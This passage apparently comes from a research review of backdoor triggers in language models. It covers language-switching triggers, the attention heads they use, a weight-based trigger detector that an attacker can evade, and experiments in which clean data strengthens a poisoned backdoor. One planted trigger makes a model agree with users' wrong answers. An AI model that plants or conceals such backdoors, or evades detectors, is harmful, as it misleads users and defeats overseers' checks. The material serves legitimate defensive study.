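If a trigger is an ordinary learned feature, the network should process it partly with components it already uses for other purposes. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the Gaperon models, in which a sequence of three Latin words switches the output from English to French or German.

One study examined attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. The researchers ran the model on a text with a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely this made the foreign-language continuation. They repeated this without triggers, replacing each head's output on English text with its average output on foreign-language text. For each model and language, they compared the ten heads with the largest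 effects in the first test with the ten in the second.

The overlap ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 on a scale where 1 means identical sets, so between three and six of the ten heads were the same. The value expected by chance was below 0.01. This favours the feature-learning view, because the trigger uses heads that the model had already developed for choosing a language. However, switching off the shared heads disrupted German output but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is a default for these models because they were trained on so much of it.

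In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Heads in the early layers combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last position in the text. No single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect. The signal persists through the middle layers, and the final layer turns it into a preference for French words.

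In many of the middle layers, classifiers that recognise French from the model's internal features labelled the triggered text as English. Yet disrupting the trigger's signal at any layer stopped the switch to French. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the signal travels in a subspace separate from the directions the model uses to represent French. They caution that the direction for natural French is poorly defined in those layers, so there is no stable direction to compare the signal with.

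The two studies are consistent with each other if the network processes the trigger separately in its middle layers, then uses the same components as for ordinary language in its final layers. The separate processing is compatible with the capacity view, which predicts that a backdoor will occupy directions that normal inputs don't use. But it doesn't predict that the trigger and ordinary language will share heads.

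Kulumba and colleagues also measured a quantity similar to a margin, the average logit of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words. Its median was 5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it. They do not give the median for natural French text, so this shows that the trigger works but not that the preference for French is abnormally strong.

The backdoor still worked when the three Latin words were reordered. Four of the five other orders set it off at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, a complete reversal, did so 70% of the time. Scrambling the pieces within the words disabled the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that alternative words could set off the backdoors it tested, but models in Souly and colleagues' language-switching experiments mostly did not respond to similar-looking triggers. Models evidently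 differ in how broadly they generalise from a trigger, but pure memorisation of a string would not explain the responses to altered versions.

A component can respond to a trigger without causing the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied triggers that make a model switch languages, using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Other features, in the stream of information passed from layer to layer, could suppress it. Similarly, an outlying margin can be a good sign of a backdoor without being what makes it work.

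### Triggers that can be read from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, offers a direct example of this distinction. The method compares a fine-tuned model with a trusted reference and looks for the token to which the change in the weights responds most strongly. For a token $k$ at a given layer, the response is

$$\sigma(k) = \|\Delta W\, x_k\|,$$

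where $\Delta W$ is the change in the weights and $x_k$ is the vector that represents the token when it reaches that layer. The actual score averages this over several weight matrices.

The raw response is nearly useless, because fine-tuning strengthens the response to many of the same tokens whether or not there is a backdoor. Khilar therefore converts it to a standard score relative to clean fine-tuned models. For example, if a common token has a response of 9 in the suspect model, and its responses in clean models have a mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its standard score is only 0.4. If "ledger" has a response of 3, and its responses in clean models have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its standard score is 10. The class-subspace method addresses a similar problem by discounting the responses that natural features produce.

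Khilar planted triggers such as "Quartz ledger:" that made a model agree with a user's wrong answer about a capital city. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two kinds of model, the highest-ranked word or word fragment came from the trigger. None of the models had more than half a billion parameters.

Under both the overfitting and feature-learning views, we would expect strong weight responses to a trigger. But when Khilar restored every weight that the method reads to its original value, the attack success rate was still 97%. In another model, retraining had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked the trigger first. The trace in the weights is therefore a sign of what happened during training, not the mechanism behind the backdoor. An attacker who penalized the trace during training hid the trigger from the method without reducing attack success or clean accuracy, although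 this test covered only two trigger designs.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

The dilution experiments of Clarke and colleagues pose a more serious problem for the idea that a repeated pattern is enough for a model to learn a backdoor. Besides their digit classifier, they fine-tuned language models, which barely learned the backdoor until they added clean examples of the same kind to the data.

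In the main experiment, a model instructed to answer in German continued lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if they mentioned Michael, and none if they did not. Passing on a habit through data that does not show it requires both copies to start from the same weights, but the effect of diluting the training data does not. This effect also appeared when the researchers fine-tuned models on old-fashioned bird names taken directly from a book.

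Neither longer training nor more poisoned data made up for the lack of clean data. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, for as many steps as were used for the largest mixture, still produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German at most 4% of the time. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German output peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and was zero when all of them were.

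Clarke and colleagues extend their regression explanation to give the share of the behaviour that the trigger should evoke:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises this to 76%. Without clean data, 100,000 poisoned examples still give only 3%.

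The model gave no German answers when general instructions replaced the clean number lists, and it needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn the backdoor even with plenty of clean ones. The formula does not explain why a second model, Gemma, learned the backdoor without clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned lists.

These results do not necessarily conflict with the near-constant poison counts. For each poisoned question, Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments always included one harmful question without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The models therefore had the contrast needed to identify the trigger, and adding unrelated clean data made little difference.

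More clean data usually reduces overfitting, but here it created the backdoor. Like the digit experiment, this result favours the feature-learning view over repetition alone. It is also consistent with the derivation behind MM-BD, which needs clean images of the source class as well as poisoned ones to reach the bound of $2\tau$. Contrast with clean data may therefore produce the large margin, when there is one. Clarke and colleagues did not measure margins, but one could test this on their digit classifier by keeping the 500 poisoned images fixed, adding clean ones, and checking whether the target class's maximum margin grows along with the attack success rate.
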